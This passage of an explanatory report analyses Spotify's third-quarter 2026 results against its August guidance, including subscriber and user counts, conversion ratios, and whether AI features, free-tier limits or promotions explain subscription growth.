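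So far, there is little sign of those extra purchases in Spotify's revenue. Spotify calculated that price rises added 49 cents to revenue per user in the second quarter, while changes in the mix of plans and countries reduced it by 14 cents and exchange rates by 2 cents. It did not mention AI credits as a cause, which is unsurprising because the feature is still on trial in one country.

### What did the third-quarter results show?

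On 22 October, Spotify reported results very close to the guidance it had given in August.

| Third quarter of 2026 | August forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Premium subscribers | 305 million | 306 million |
| Monthly active users | 788 million | 788 million |
| Revenue | About €5.0 billion | €4.969 billion |
| Gross margin | 32.9% | 33.0% |
| Operating income | €670 million | €672 million |

Premium brought in €4.487 billion and advertising €482 million, Houghton reported. (Both figures have also appeared as second-quarter revenue, but they belong to the third quarter.)

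Cobb (2026) wrote in *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%* that revenue narrowly beat analysts' estimate of €4.98 billion. The rounded figure of €5.0 billion is above that estimate, but the exact figure was slightly below it.

Net profit fell 42% from a year earlier, to €518 million, mainly because Spotify made less from financial items (€33 million, down from €245 million) and owed more tax, 杨 reported. AI spending was not the main reason, since operating income, which is calculated after AI costs, rose 15%.

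The results show that Spotify could pay for its AI features and still meet its profit forecast. They are weaker evidence of whether the features won subscribers. Spotify had included the free-tier limits and the AI spending in its August guidance, so meeting that guidance shows that Spotify predicted their combined effect fairly well, not that either succeeded. The extra million subscribers are weak evidence too, because Spotify had also beaten its second-quarter forecast by a million.

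#### Did a larger share of users pay?

Spotify does not publish a conversion rate for each quarter, but dividing subscribers by monthly active users gives a rough substitute.

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | 713 million | 751 million | 761 million | 777 million | 788 million |
| Premium subscribers | 281 million | 290 million | 293 million | 300 million | 306 million |
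| Subscribers as a share of users | 39.4% | 38.6% | 38.5% | 38.6% | 38.8% |

Subscribers' share of monthly active users rose slightly in the third quarter but was still lower than a year earlier. It rose because the number of free users grew more slowly. Spotify added 11 million monthly active users in the third quarter, compared with 16 million in the second. If it had added 16 million again and ended with the same number of subscribers, the share would have stayed at 38.6%.

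The worldwide average conversion rate can also fall while conversion improves in every country, if Spotify grows fastest where few people pay. Cobb reported that half of Spotify's users in Sweden, its oldest market, pay. A million new users there would therefore affect the average very differently from a million in India.

Excluding currency movements, premium revenue rose 15% in the third quarter, with 9% more subscribers and 7.5% more revenue per subscriber, according to AlphaSense's *Spotify Technology S.A. Earnings* (2026). Growth had been nearly the same in the second quarter, at 9% for subscribers and 7.4% for revenue per subscriber. Any effect of AI features or free-tier limits was still too small to see in these totals.

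#### What else could have brought in subscribers?

Spotify was doing several other things that could attract people to Premium or keep them there.

| Possible cause | Why it could matter |
|---|---|
| Promotional offers | Spotify reported strong sign-ups from a global campaign in the second quarter, and spent €12 million more on free trials than a year earlier |
| Concert tickets | Reserved gives devoted fans in the United States early access if they have Premium |
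| Free-tier limits | People may pay to avoid advertisements or delays |
| Rivals' prices | Apple Music announced a price rise in July |
| Audiobooks | The share of Premium subscribers who listen to them more than doubled this year |
| AI features | People may subscribe to use them, or stay because they like them |

Several features and promotions can influence the same subscription. An American might see an ad for a free trial, join to get a concert ticket, then stay for the audiobooks and DJ. Spotify would count one new subscriber, and nobody could calculate from its quarterly totals how much each feature contributed.

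It is hard to tell even from the timing whether the AI features won subscribers. India's delay on new releases applied for only about a month of the third quarter, while Prompted Playlists and some of the AI trials had started well before the delay. People who joined on a promotional offer in the second quarter may also have decided in the third whether to stay.

Spotify's clearest example of a feature bringing in subscribers did not depend on generative AI. For its 20th anniversary, Spotify showed people their first day on the service, the first song they streamed and their most-played artist. Nearly 100 million people used the feature in its first six days, and Spotify says it helped produce the company's biggest day ever for new subscriptions. A sudden jump in subscriptions after a launch is better evidence that a feature attracts subscribers than a large number of users is, but Spotify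 did not say how many people subscribed that day or whether it was also running a promotion.

Spotify reports subscribers only for large regions, so outsiders cannot compare individual countries, which would be more useful than looking at worldwide totals. If country figures showed that subscriptions grew faster in India after August than in similar countries without the new limits, the limits would be a likely cause. Ireland could also be compared with Britain, because Spotify first released Talk to Spotify in Ireland but not Britain.

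Spotify forecasts 316 million subscribers and 818 million monthly active users for the fourth quarter. Subscribers would again make up 38.6% of users, so Spotify does not seem to expect a sudden improvement in conversion. It would add 10 million subscribers, compared with 9 million in the same quarter of 2025, but the AI features, the free-tier limits and the promotions could each explain the extra 1 million.
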